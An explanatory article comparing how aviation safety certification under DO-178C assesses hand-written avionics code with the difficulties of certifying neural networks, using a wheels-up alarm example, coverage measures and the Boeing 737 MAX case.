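# How aviation and automotive safety certification treats neural networks compared with hand-written software

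## What safety certification asks of software

Safety certification is the process by which a manufacturer shows that a product meets legal safety requirements before people depend on it. Aircraft and cars both go through some form of it, and both now use software for tasks such as moving an airliner's control surfaces or applying a car's emergency brakes. The manufacturer needs evidence that this software does what its makers intended and nothing else. Engineers developed ways to provide that evidence for programs that people write line by line. Regulators and manufacturers are still working out what the equivalent evidence would be for neural networks, which came later and learn their behaviour from data.

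### Designed and learned components

A designed component is software whose behaviour people specified and wrote, so that each part traces to a stated requirement. One example is an alarm that warns pilots they are about to land with the wheels up. Engineers could start with a requirement that the alarm must sound whenever the aircraft is below 500 feet (an illustrative figure) with its wheels still up. A programmer then writes a line of code that compares the height with 500 and checks a switch on the landing gear. Anyone can see which requirement that line serves, and a tester can try 499 feet and 501.

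The engineers could instead collect several thousand recorded approaches, ask pilots to mark the moments when an alarm should have sounded, and train a neural network on the recordings. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, a little at a time until its output agrees with the pilots' marks. The finished network might do the job well, and might even stay quiet on a deliberate low pass, which the one-line rule cannot do. But no particular weight stands for 500 feet, and nobody can point to the part that implements the requirement, because the engineers never wrote one. Software whose behaviour comes from training on data is called a learned component.

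Neural networks are attractive for jobs where no one knows how to write the rule, such as finding a runway or a pedestrian in a camera image. A wheels-up alarm doesn't need one because its rule is easy to state.

### Who decides

An aircraft maker applies for a type certificate, which is an aviation authority's approval of the design. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Airlines cannot carry passengers in the new type until the authority has examined the evidence and issued the certificate.

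Cars in Europe need type approval. The carmaker submits a vehicle type and its documents to a national approval authority, and test organisations check it against common regulations. An approval from one EU country is valid in all of them.

American carmakers certify that their vehicles meet the federal motor vehicle safety standards and sell them without prior government approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration tests cars and investigates defects afterwards, and it can order a recall.

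### Laws, standards and accepted means of compliance

Three kinds of document govern safety certification, and they differ greatly in how binding they are. United States law for large aircraft includes section 25.1309, a regulation on equipment and systems, which requires that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable" and not result from any single failure. The regulation binds every applicant, but it does not specify how to show that a computer program meets this requirement.

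The method comes from a standard, which has no legal force of its own. The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, published in 2011 by RTCA, an American body whose committees draw on industry and government. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes an equivalent text as ED-12C.

An accepted means of compliance is a method that a regulator has announced it will accept as showing that an applicant meets the law. In the United States, the FAA's circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) gives DO-178C this status. According to the FAA, the standard is not the only acceptable means and the circular is neither mandatory nor a regulation, but an applicant who chooses this route must follow the circular in all applicable respects. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*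 (2017) is the European equivalent. An applicant there may propose an alternative if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it for that product. The FAA's *AC 20-171* (2011) likewise described how to propose a replacement for all or part of DO-178B, the previous edition.

An applicant with a neural network needs a method that the authority will accept, not necessarily a new law. The method nearly everybody uses was developed around code written by people. For cars, the corresponding standard is ISO 26262, which covers the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles and has its own scale of grades. For machine learning in aviation, EASA has published a series of concept papers that propose guidance ahead of binding rules.

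### Grading software by what its failure would do

Certification starts with a hazard assessment. Engineers list the functions of the aircraft and its systems and work out what would happen if each one stopped working or worked wrongly, given the phase of flight, the weather and what the crew could do about it. Each bad outcome is called a "failure condition". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the circular on section 25.1309, sorts these conditions into five classes and sets a permitted frequency for each. Under DO-178C, the class determines the development assurance level (DAL), a letter from A to E that sets how much evidence the software needs.

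| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion, or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people outside the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million, or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload; possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000, or less | C |
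| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000, or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the aim is fewer than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each kill people, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, which gives the limit of one in a billion flight hours. Europe's rules for large aircraft use the same limit, according to the training company Sassofia (2024). The FAA treats its numbers as aids to engineering judgement, and meeting them provides some of the evidence a design needs, though not necessarily enough.

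Besides limiting how often catastrophes may occur, the requirement forbids any single failure from causing one, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. Two computers running the same program share its bugs, so the second computer protects against a burnt-out chip but not against a programming mistake.

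The applicant proposes and justifies the levels. Under the FAA's *AC 20-174* (2011), it proposes one level for each aircraft function and another, the item development assurance level (IDAL), for each piece of software or hardware that helps perform that function.

This grading does not depend on how the software works inside. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change of wind that can be deadly near the ground. The software may be very complex, but its possible failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of prediction. A neural network doing the same job would have the same possible failures and so receive the same letter grade. Certification treats neural networks and hand-written software differently only when the manufacturer has to produce the evidence required for that grade.

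### Why the evidence concerns development

For a pump or a relay, the evidence can include a failure rate measured from service records, because parts wear out. Software does not wear out. Any fault in it was there from the start and stays hidden until a particular input triggers it. The older way to find such faults was exhaustive testing, which the FAA still considers suitable for simple systems. For complex systems, the FAA calls it either impossible, because nobody can determine all the states the system might enter, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. A program with just two 32-bit numbers as input has about 18 billion billion possible input combinations, and running them all at a million tests a second would take more than 500,000 years.

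Aviation adopted development assurance, which the FAA defines as the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. The more severe the failure condition, the more rigorous those actions have to be. In a joint report, EASA and FAA specialists describe development assurance as the common methodology for certifying complex aircraft systems. A DAL A label on a program describes how people built and checked it, and doesn't mean anyone has measured that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

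### The three-billion-hour sum

Could anyone measure it? Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of λ times per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is then e^(−λT). A tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion needs a clean run so long that a program with exactly that rate would manage it only 5% of the time:

e^(−T/1,000,000,000) = 0.05, which gives T = 1,000,000,000 × ln 20 ≈ 3 billion hours.

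Three billion failure-free hours is roughly 340,000 years of operation, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. If the program failed once and the engineers left it unchanged, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours. If they fixed the bug, they would have a new program and the count would restart at zero. The same calculation for a major failure condition, at one failure per 100,000 hours, gives about 300,000 hours, which three dozen test rigs could complete in a year. Testing alone can therefore support the lower grades, but it falls short by several orders of magnitude at the highest.

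Two papers from the early 1990s made this argument in detail. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center assume that every input has the same small chance of triggering a fault. This amounts to the constant rate in the sum above, and they point out that a chance that varied during the flight would require even more testing. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is ten billion hours, so a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They find an exception for slow systems, such as a program that receives one input a day, which would need about 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. The exception doesn't cover digital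 flight control systems, which take ten or more inputs a second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different argument. They too assume a constant failure rate, and they take the tests to be representative of real use. They show that someone with no prior opinion about a program, after watching it run for some time without failure, should give it an even chance of running for that long again before it fails. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require having already observed a billion. (This is less than three billion because even odds are a weaker demand than 95% confidence.) Someone with strong prior beliefs could manage with less testing, but the conclusion would then depend mainly on those beliefs. They calculate that, with a thousand hours of tests, one can conclude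 that the median time to failure is a million hours only by more or less believing it at the start.

Both pairs of researchers looked for ways around this calculation. One is to extrapolate from the rate at which testing finds bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this on failure data from six programs and found that the last bug they would need to remove would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. Another is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and choose the output by majority vote, which works well if the versions fail independently. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

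A development process's good track record cannot demonstrate a very low failure probability either, which is a problem for development assurance. If a method has produced a satisfactory program n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who began with no opinion should give the next program a (n+1)/(n+2) chance of being satisfactory. After ten successes out of ten, the chance of failure is still one in twelve. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) repeats their earlier summary of DO-178B, in which the rules call for a very low failure probability, nobody can prove it in practice, and authorities therefore adopt "some other, insufficient method". Defenders of the standard argued from the same arithmetic that DO-178B was right not to ask for the number, since nobody can demonstrate it.

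The two camps agree about the calculation but disagree about whether a careful development process justifies as much trust as authorities place in it. Littlewood and Strigini complain that hardly anyone has collected the data needed to settle the question. One response is to rely less on software. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini cited British nuclear guidelines under which a safety analysis could never assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a separate safety mechanism had to provide any further reduction in risk.

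Some of the pessimism about quantifying software reliability is now out of date. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify it in at least one meaningful case, and that a manufacturer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk there. He accepts that this will not be practical everywhere, so he doubts that standards will ever require it.

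Computing has also become cheap. Ten thousand computers, each simulating flight a hundred times faster than real time, would get through three billion hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini accept this, but reply that the doubt then moves to whether the test set-up is faithful to real operation and whether the automatic check that marks each answer right or wrong can be trusted. An engineer can write that check directly from the requirement for the wheels-up alarm, but the check for a network that looks for runways in camera images needs the right answer for every image, which no requirement contains.

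## How hand-written avionics code is assured under DO-178C

Under DO-178C, engineers turn the aircraft's needs into software requirements, the requirements into a design, the design into source code, and the source code into the instructions that the computer runs. They check each item against the one it came from and record the check. The certification authority's confidence in the finished program rests largely on those records.

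DO-178C separates objectives, which the developer must achieve, from activities, which are proposed ways of achieving them. An applicant may choose other activities if there is evidence that they meet the objective (Pothon, 2012, *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*).

### From plans to object code

Before writing any requirements, the developer writes plans that describe the methods, tools and coding standards the team will use. The developer submits the main one, the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, to the authority for agreement. Checking that the team keeps to its plans takes a lot of work. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes how the FAA delegates much of it to Designated Engineering Representatives, who hold FAA approval but work for the companies concerned. He concedes that this looks like a fox guarding a henhouse, but insiders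 know the system better than outside reviewers would, and there are more of them.

The wheels-up alarm shows the order of the work (the figures are again illustrative). High-level requirements state what the software must do, which here is to sound the alarm within one second whenever the aircraft is below 500 feet and the wheels are not locked down. The architecture divides the program into parts and specifies what data passes between them. Low-level requirements then describe each part in enough detail for a programmer to code it directly. For example, one routine compares the height with 500 and another reads the switch on the landing gear. The programmer writes source code from these requirements, and a compiler translates it into object code, the machine instructions that run in the aircraft.

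Designers usually add behaviour that the original requirements did not ask for. Suppose the height sensor sometimes sends a wild value, and the designer decides to ignore any reading that differs by more than 200 feet from the one before. In DO-178C this is a derived requirement, meaning one that specifies behaviour beyond the higher-level requirements. This rule could delay the alarm when the aircraft crosses the edge of a cliff, so the designer has to write it down, give a reason for it, and pass it to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole aircraft.

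The developer keeps traceability links from each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The links must work in both directions so that the team can find requirements it has not implemented or tested, as well as code that no requirement calls for.

For level A software, the comparison extends to the object code. A compiler may insert instructions that don't correspond to any line of source code, such as a check that a number is within range. Pothon points out that DO-178C makes verifying such code an explicit objective, and that this objective covers every tool that helps produce the final program, while the earlier rule covered only the compiler.

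### How much evidence each level needs

Rapita Systems, which sells software testing tools, gives the number of objectives at each development assurance level and how many of them need independence. Ansys' *What is DO-178C* defines a check as independent when the person doing it did not produce the item being checked. Rushby gives the totals for the previous edition, DO-178B.

| Level | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C | Of these, with independence |
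|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | 71 | 33 |
| B | 65 | 69 | 21 |
| C | 57 | 62 | 8 |
| D | 28 | 26 | 5 |

Level E has no objectives. Some other counts of the independent checks are slightly lower. EASA expects an applicant to satisfy every objective for the assigned level. Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle* classes 43 of the 71 objectives as verification.

Level A adds only two objectives to those of level B, a check on instructions that the compiler added and the strictest measure of test coverage, which is explained below. The larger difference is that level A requires a dozen more checks to be done independently. DO-178C made level D lighter by no longer requiring the developer to submit low-level requirements or source code as evidence, which makes it easier to use bought-in software at that level.

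### Testing against the requirements

Testers derive their tests from the requirements. For the alarm, they would try 499 and 501 feet with the wheels up, then with the wheels down. They also run robustness tests, which feed the software abnormal inputs such as a negative height or no signal. These tests must also come from the requirements, so if the requirements don't specify what the alarm should do without a height signal, the tester will discover the omission.

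Tests written to match the code do not count. Hayhurst (2001), in a tutorial for NASA and the FAA, explains that someone who works from the code tends to treat whatever it does as correct. If the programmer typed 50 feet instead of 500, a tester reading the code would try 49 and 51 feet and pass the program. A tester also cannot tell from the code alone that it omits a requirement.

Requirements-based tests can all pass even when the program contains code that no requirement mentions. Engineers therefore measure structural coverage by running these tests and recording how much of the code's structure they exercise.

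### Three measures of coverage

Suppose the program sounds the alarm if "(A and B) or C" is true. A means the aircraft is below 500 feet, B means the wheels are not locked down, and C means the pilot is pressing a button to test the alarm. Each letter is a condition, and the whole expression is a decision.

Statement coverage, which applies to levels A to C, means that the tests have run every statement at least once. If the code acts only when an aircraft is low and its wheels are up, a single test with both conditions true can achieve this. That test would also pass if the programmer had written "or" in place of "and".

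Levels A and B also require decision coverage, meaning that every decision has come out both true and false during testing. Two tests are enough, such as the first one and another with the aircraft high, its wheels down and nobody pressing the button. But the incorrect program "A or B or C" would also pass both tests, even though it would sound the alarm on every normal landing.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which only level A needs, adds that each condition must be shown to affect the outcome on its own. Four tests achieve this:

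| Test | A: below 500 feet | B: wheels not locked down | C: test button pressed | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Sounds |
| 2 | False | True | False | Silent |
| 3 | True | False | False | Silent |
| 4 | True | False | True | Sounds |

Only the height condition changes between tests 1 and 2, and the alarm changes with it. Tests 1 and 3 isolate the wheels in the same way, and tests 3 and 4 isolate the button. The faulty program "A or B or C" would fail test 2 because it would sound the alarm.

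Testing every combination of three conditions would take eight tests, and the number doubles with each extra condition. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) needs a minimum of only one more test than there are conditions. Hayhurst reports a count of the logical expressions in level A software from five avionics units on two aircraft models. Of about 20,000 expressions, 81% had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. With 36 conditions, testing every combination would take about 22 years at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC could take as few as 37 tests.

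The number of tests MC/DC requires depends partly on how the programmer structures the code. Hayhurst gives an example equivalent to "(P or Q) and R", which needs four tests as one expression. If the programmer instead stores the result of "P or Q" on one line and combines it with R on the next, three tests satisfy MC/DC for both lines, although the program behaves identically.

Engineers also disagree about whether MC/DC is worth its cost. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, describes a survey in which many developers called it difficult and exorbitantly expensive. Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, says there is little evidence about how effective it is. Rushby thinks MC/DC not only makes testing thorough but also makes teams write very detailed requirements, because tests that come from the requirements can reach every branch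 of the code only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code.

### What a coverage gap reveals

Suppose the programmer added the test button for maintenance staff, although the requirements never mentioned it. Testers working from the requirements would have no reason to press it, so they would run only tests 1, 2 and 3. Those tests reach every statement and produce both outcomes, which is enough for level B. At level A, the coverage analysis would show that no test had isolated the effect of C.

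The team then has to find out why no test pressed the button. If the requirements cover it and the testers missed it, they write the missing test. If the button is useful but has no requirement, the team adds one, has the safety engineers review it, and tests against it. If the button is a mistake, the team removes it. The team may not write a test for the button solely because it is in the code.

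Dead code is code that was left in by mistake and can never run. DO-178C classes it as extraneous code, along with other code left in by mistake, including code that does run. The developer must remove all extraneous code from the program that flies. Rushby explains that code that looks unreachable can sometimes run, because the software can behave in ways the requirements did not anticipate.

Deactivated code is in the program on purpose, for example to support equipment that only some airlines buy. It traces to requirements like any other code. The developer has to plan for it from the start and design a mechanism that stops it from running in the wrong aircraft.

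### Proof and tool qualification

Developers can replace some testing with mathematical proof. This was hard under DO-178B because, as Rushby notes, much of its text on verification used the word "test". DO-333, the formal methods supplement published with DO-178C, accepts a proof as evidence only if the mathematical model is a conservative representation of the software and the analysis method is sound. A sound analysis may report errors that aren't there, but it never misses a real error of the kind it looks for.

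Cofer and Miller, in *DO-333 case studies*, apply three formal methods to a flight guidance system with two channels. In theorem proving, a person builds a logical argument and a program checks each step. In model checking, a program searches every state the system can reach for one that breaks a stated rule. Abstract interpretation works with ranges of values. For example, if a height is always between 0 and 50,000, then twice the height is never above 100,000, so storing the result will never overflow a variable that can hold 100,000. The study illustrates the evidence each method can supply but is not a complete certification.

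Manufacturers have also used these methods on products. Engineers at Rockwell Collins, an avionics maker that is now part of Collins Aerospace, verified the mode logic of the FCS 5000 flight control system, which determines the active autopilot mode. They also proved that the AAMP7G processor isolates programs that share it from one another. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* describes both projects. The engineers designed some of these systems as executable diagrams, and *Software Model Checking Takes Off* (Miller, Whalen and Cofer, 2010) describes software that translates such diagrams into a form that a model checker can analyse. Airbus has made tools based on abstract interpretation part of its avionics software development.

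A faulty tool can produce a wrong proof or coverage figure, so DO-178C requires developers to qualify a tool, or provide evidence that it works, if its output replaces a check that people would otherwise make. DO-330, the standard for tool qualification, has five levels of rigour. The strictest, TQL-1, applies to a tool that generates code for level A software when nobody checks that code afterwards. A tool that only looks for errors can usually qualify at the lightest level, TQL-5, because the worst it can do is miss one. It needs the stricter TQL-4 at software levels A and B if the developer also uses its results to skip other checks. Most developers leave their compilers unqualified and test the object code instead, which is often easier than gathering evidence about the compiler.

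### Why simple designs are cheaper to certify

Under these rules, a complicated program costs more to certify than a simple one. Each extra condition in a level A decision needs at least one more test, and each extra function needs its own requirements, trace links and reviews. Proof also gets harder as the number of possible states grows.

Engineers respond by keeping the critical part small. DO-178C recognises both partitioning, which keeps functions on a shared computer from disturbing one another, and safety monitoring. Rushby describes a monitor as a small program that checks another system's outputs and raises an alarm when they break a safety requirement. Other systems then ignore those outputs, so the aircraft loses the function, which is often less dangerous than having it misbehave. The monitor is simple enough that engineers have a realistic chance of getting it completely right.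 It can still raise false alarms, which the safety assessment has to allow for.

The FAA certifies complete aircraft and engines, never software on its own, because many hazards come from unexpected interactions between systems, even simple ones. In one incident Rushby mentions, the slats, the panels on the front of the wing that add lift, retracted during take-off because of false signals that the thrust reversers had unlatched.

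### The service record

Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to software error. Besides the standard, he credits the investigation of every accident, the slow pace of design change, and the companies' long experience and strong safety culture. Software had also prevented deaths through improved ground proximity warning systems, which had largely eliminated accidents in which disoriented pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground. Such accidents had previously caused half of all aviation deaths.

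In a lesser failure in 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 made manoeuvres its pilots had not commanded. According to New Electronics' *Meeting critical aerospace requirements with DO-178B*, a software error had allowed a navigation unit to accept data from a failed accelerometer, and the tests had not covered every input condition. Among events involving software, Rushby counts one accident with serious injuries and several incidents. The programs concerned had flown for far less than a billion hours, so he suggests the failure rate of recent software may be around one in 10 million hours, or worse.

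He uses this figure to examine how evidence of correct code, which is what DO-178C asks for, could support a limit on failure rates. His link between the two is the probability that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs:

P(failure) ≤ P(program is imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Aircraft certification in effect sets the last term to 1 by assuming that an imperfect program will fail. A failure rate of one in a billion would then require an equally small chance of imperfection, and Rushby doubts that any development process can achieve that. He thinks it plausible that the extensive testing of whole systems and aircraft brings the chance that an imperfect program fails below one in a thousand. A failure rate of one in 10 million then implies that a level A program has up to a one in 10,000 chance of being imperfect. He admits that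 he is simplifying, for instance by mixing failures per hour with failures per use. His estimate would still explain how DO-178C can have a good record without having shown what the law requires.

Accident reports and anecdotal evidence suggest to Rushby that essentially all flight software failures come from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. Traceability and coverage start from the requirements, so they work well at catching code that departs from them but cannot show that the requirements are right.

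### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, severely tested this diagnosis. Boeing had added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the aircraft to make the controls feel familiar. When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) became too high in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

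On 28 October 2018, the crew of a Lion Air 737 MAX received a false stall warning, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. They used cutout switches to stop it and landed, but the captain's report left out most of what had happened. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) reports that the aircraft took off the next morning with the same faults and a different crew. It crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed the following March, bringing the total deaths to 346.

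The software did what Boeing had designed it to do. In its review before the aircraft returned to service, the FAA (2021) listed two design choices first among the safety issues, MCAS's reliance on a single angle-of-attack sensor and its ability to reset and push the nose down again. A tester working from Boeing's requirements would have fed in a high angle, checked that the stabiliser moved, and recorded a pass. The code could have had complete MC/DC and still flown the aircraft into the sea, because nothing in the requirements would have led a tester to ask whether the sensor's reading was correct.

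The hazard assessment should have caught this. Indonesian investigators, whose conclusions AirInsight reproduces, found that Boeing had rated unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as "Major", the middle of the five classes. That rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. It also exempted MCAS from the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, which covers only failures rated catastrophic. During development, Boeing had extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement.

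The rating depended on how quickly pilots would react, and Boeing assumed they would respond within three seconds. On both Lion Air flights the crews took about eight seconds, according to Engineering News' *Indonesia report on 737 MAX crash faults Boeing design*. The NTSB, the American accident investigation agency, wrote in 2019 that the assumptions followed FAA guidance and that manufacturers were still using the same process for other aircraft.

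Other reviewers faulted the oversight. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities and NASA commissioned by the FAA, concluded in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that MCAS was "not evaluated as a complete and integrated function", as Reuters quoted it. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel also found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it, and that Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf had faced "undue pressures". Rushby had listed such delegation among the practices that might explain the good record.

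The aircraft also had an ordinary software bug. A warning light should have told pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but it worked only if the airline had bought a separate optional feature, and Lion Air had not. The bug did not cause MCAS to push the nose down, but the investigators concluded that it denied the crew useful information.

Whether the MAX ended the clean record that Rushby described depends on what counts as a software error. MCAS met its requirements, but it failed twice when measured against what those requirements should have been, which is Rushby's test of perfection.

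### Replacing the checklist with an argument

Long before the MAX, the US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) proposed that developers present a "dependability case", an explicit argument that outsiders can evaluate. The case would combine tests and analysis, with evidence about the development process in a supporting role. The report also argued for judging software as part of a whole system, including its operators and organisation, rather than by the number of bugs in its code. Rushby similarly complains that DO-178B never explains why meeting its objectives should make an aircraft safe, which makes it hard to judge whether a new technique is an adequate substitute for an old one.

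Explicit safety arguments can fail too. Rushby cites a review of the 2006 crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, which found that the aircraft's safety case was worthless. He thinks a standard that many experts have debated may be more reliable than a single company's argument for its own product.

The Overarching Properties are an attempt to keep the discipline without the long list. Specialists began work on them in 2015, in the hope that the FAA would eventually accept them as a means of compliance, and Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, sets them out. There are three, and an applicant may show them by any convincing argument:

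- Intent: the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete, compared with what people actually want from it.
- Correctness: the product does what that description states, under the conditions it can be expected to meet.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the description does not call for has no unacceptable effect.

Most of DO-178C's objectives address correctness. Traceability and structural coverage also support innocuity by exposing code with no corresponding requirement. MCAS failed on intent, which DO-178C leaves mostly to the aircraft-level safety assessment.

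Because the properties do not mention code, requirements documents or coverage, an applicant could in principle argue that a component satisfies them even if it has none of these. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, published by the FAA's research centre in July 2026, applies the properties to a machine-learning system at the highest assurance level.

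## What goes wrong when the same steps are applied to a neural network

Engineers could also build the wheels-up alarm as a neural network, and a very small one is enough. The one below has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. A hidden unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive or zero if it is not. Suppose the engineers trained the network on recorded approaches that all began below 1,500 feet. (The weights are invented, but training produces untidy numbers like these.)

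unit 1 = max(0, −1.9 × height + 2.7 × gear − 1.6)

unit 2 = max(0, 0.7 × height + 0.2 × gear − 1.5)

score = 2.1 × unit 1 + 0.6 × unit 2 − 0.3

Height is in thousands of feet. Gear is 0 when the wheels are locked down and 1 when they are not. The alarm sounds when the score is above zero.

| Height | Wheels | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 feet | Up | 0.53 | 0 | 0.81 | Sounds |
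| 300 feet | Down | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | Silent |
| 1,000 feet | Up | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | Silent |
| 10,000 feet | Up | 0 | 5.70 | 3.12 | Sounds |

The first three answers are right, but the last is badly wrong because the alarm would sound throughout the cruise, when the wheels should be up.

### The requirement becomes a data set

We can tell that the last row is wrong because the alarm has a written requirement, but engineers mostly want networks for tasks that don't have one. A requirement to "detect an aircraft" in a camera image would need low-level requirements stating which patterns of pixels count as an aircraft, including one at dusk, one half hidden by cloud and one that is three pixels wide. Nobody can write those, so engineers collect images, label the ones that contain aircraft, and use the data set in place of the requirements.

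*AFE 87 Final Report* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), a study by aircraft makers, avionics companies, NASA and the FAA, concludes that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification, because nobody can guarantee that it is complete or even representative. American regulations require equipment to perform its intended function under all foreseeable operating conditions, which for a camera include rain, snow, dust, icing and a scratched lens. A reviewer can notice that a page of requirements doesn't mention snow, but it is much harder to find what is missing from a few hundred thousand photographs.

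In the report, Redman and colleagues also repeat as fact a famous story about a military network that learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones, although the essay they cite for it is titled *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. In the story, the network scored well in tests but failed in the field because the enemy photographs were taken on overcast days and the friendly ones on sunny days. The tiny network has the same defect. Its recordings never went above 1,500 feet, so training did not teach it to stay silent at 10,000 feet.

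### No weight traces to a requirement

Suppose a tester tries 501 feet with the wheels up. The alarm sounds, because this network actually switches at 504 feet. In a hand-written program, someone would find the number 504 and change it to 500. The network contains no such number. Its switching height depends on five of its nine weights:

(2.7 − 1.6 − 0.3 ÷ 2.1) ÷ 1.9 = 0.504 thousand feet

With a network this small, an engineer can work backwards and change the 1.6 to 1.607. A network with millions of weights has no usable formula for this, so engineers normally add examples and retrain it. Retraining can change every weight, including those behind answers that were already right.

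Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, consider it practically impossible to map the weights of a real network to its functions, which makes DO-178C's traceability objectives unachievable. A developer can print every weight and connection, but, as Redman and colleagues observe, the printout does not describe the intended behaviour.

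*Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), by Aravantinos and Diehl, proposes linking a network's high-level requirements to its training data and recording each version of the network along with how much its score improved. This would show how the network was developed, but one of the paper's reviewers objected that the approach gives no confidence that the trained network will meet those requirements.

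### The code is easy to certify

The program that runs the tiny network is about a dozen lines long. It loops over the units, multiplies and adds, replaces any negative total with zero, and then checks whether the final score is above zero. A programmer could write it from a few low-level requirements and trace every line to them. It does nearly the same amount of work on every run, so engineers can calculate its longest running time. A network with a million weights runs on the same code with longer loops.

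The difficulty is in the weights. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, who develop AI-based software at the aviation company Xwing, consider the trained weights at least as important as the code that processes them (*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, 2023).

A frozen neural network always gives the same output for the same input. The tiny network will give a score of 0.81 at 300 feet with the wheels up however many times anyone runs it. People still often say that the problem is non-determinism. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), for instance, describes the output of such systems as "non-deterministic by design" and contrasts neural networks with systems that always answer the same input in the same way. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, call the outputs "neither random nor unpredictable". The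 committee writing the new aviation standard for machine learning takes the same view in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), which treats a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect.

Training usually starts from random weights, so training twice on the same data can give two different networks. A system that keeps learning in service would change its answers over time. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that moving a network from the training computers to the aircraft's computers can also introduce small discrepancies. Developers can deal with all three problems by freezing the model and checking the copy installed in the aircraft.

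Accuracy statistics for networks can also cause confusion. A frozen network that is 97% accurate on a set of test images fails on the same 3% of them every time. The uncertainty is about which images the aircraft will encounter. Redman and colleagues worry that engineers may not trust a claim of repeatability when they don't understand the network's internal states. But their evidence is mostly that slight changes to an input can change the output, which can also happen in a fully deterministic program.

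### Two tests cover everything

DO-178C requires structural coverage analysis at level A. A test at 300 feet with the wheels up gives unit 1 a positive total and unit 2 a negative one, so it covers both outcomes of the instruction that replaces negatives with zero. That test also sounds the alarm, while a second test at 1,000 feet leaves it silent. Both tests pass, and because each decision in the program has only one condition, together they achieve complete modified condition/decision coverage.

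A robustness test at 10,000 feet would find the fault, but nothing in the coverage report indicates that one is needed. In hand-written code, the behaviour at 10,000 feet would need its own branch, and the report would show that no test had reached that branch.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, note that a single test can reach 100% coverage even in a larger network, because every input passes through all the neurons. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that developers can meet the structural coverage objectives for a network, but that doing so means very little.

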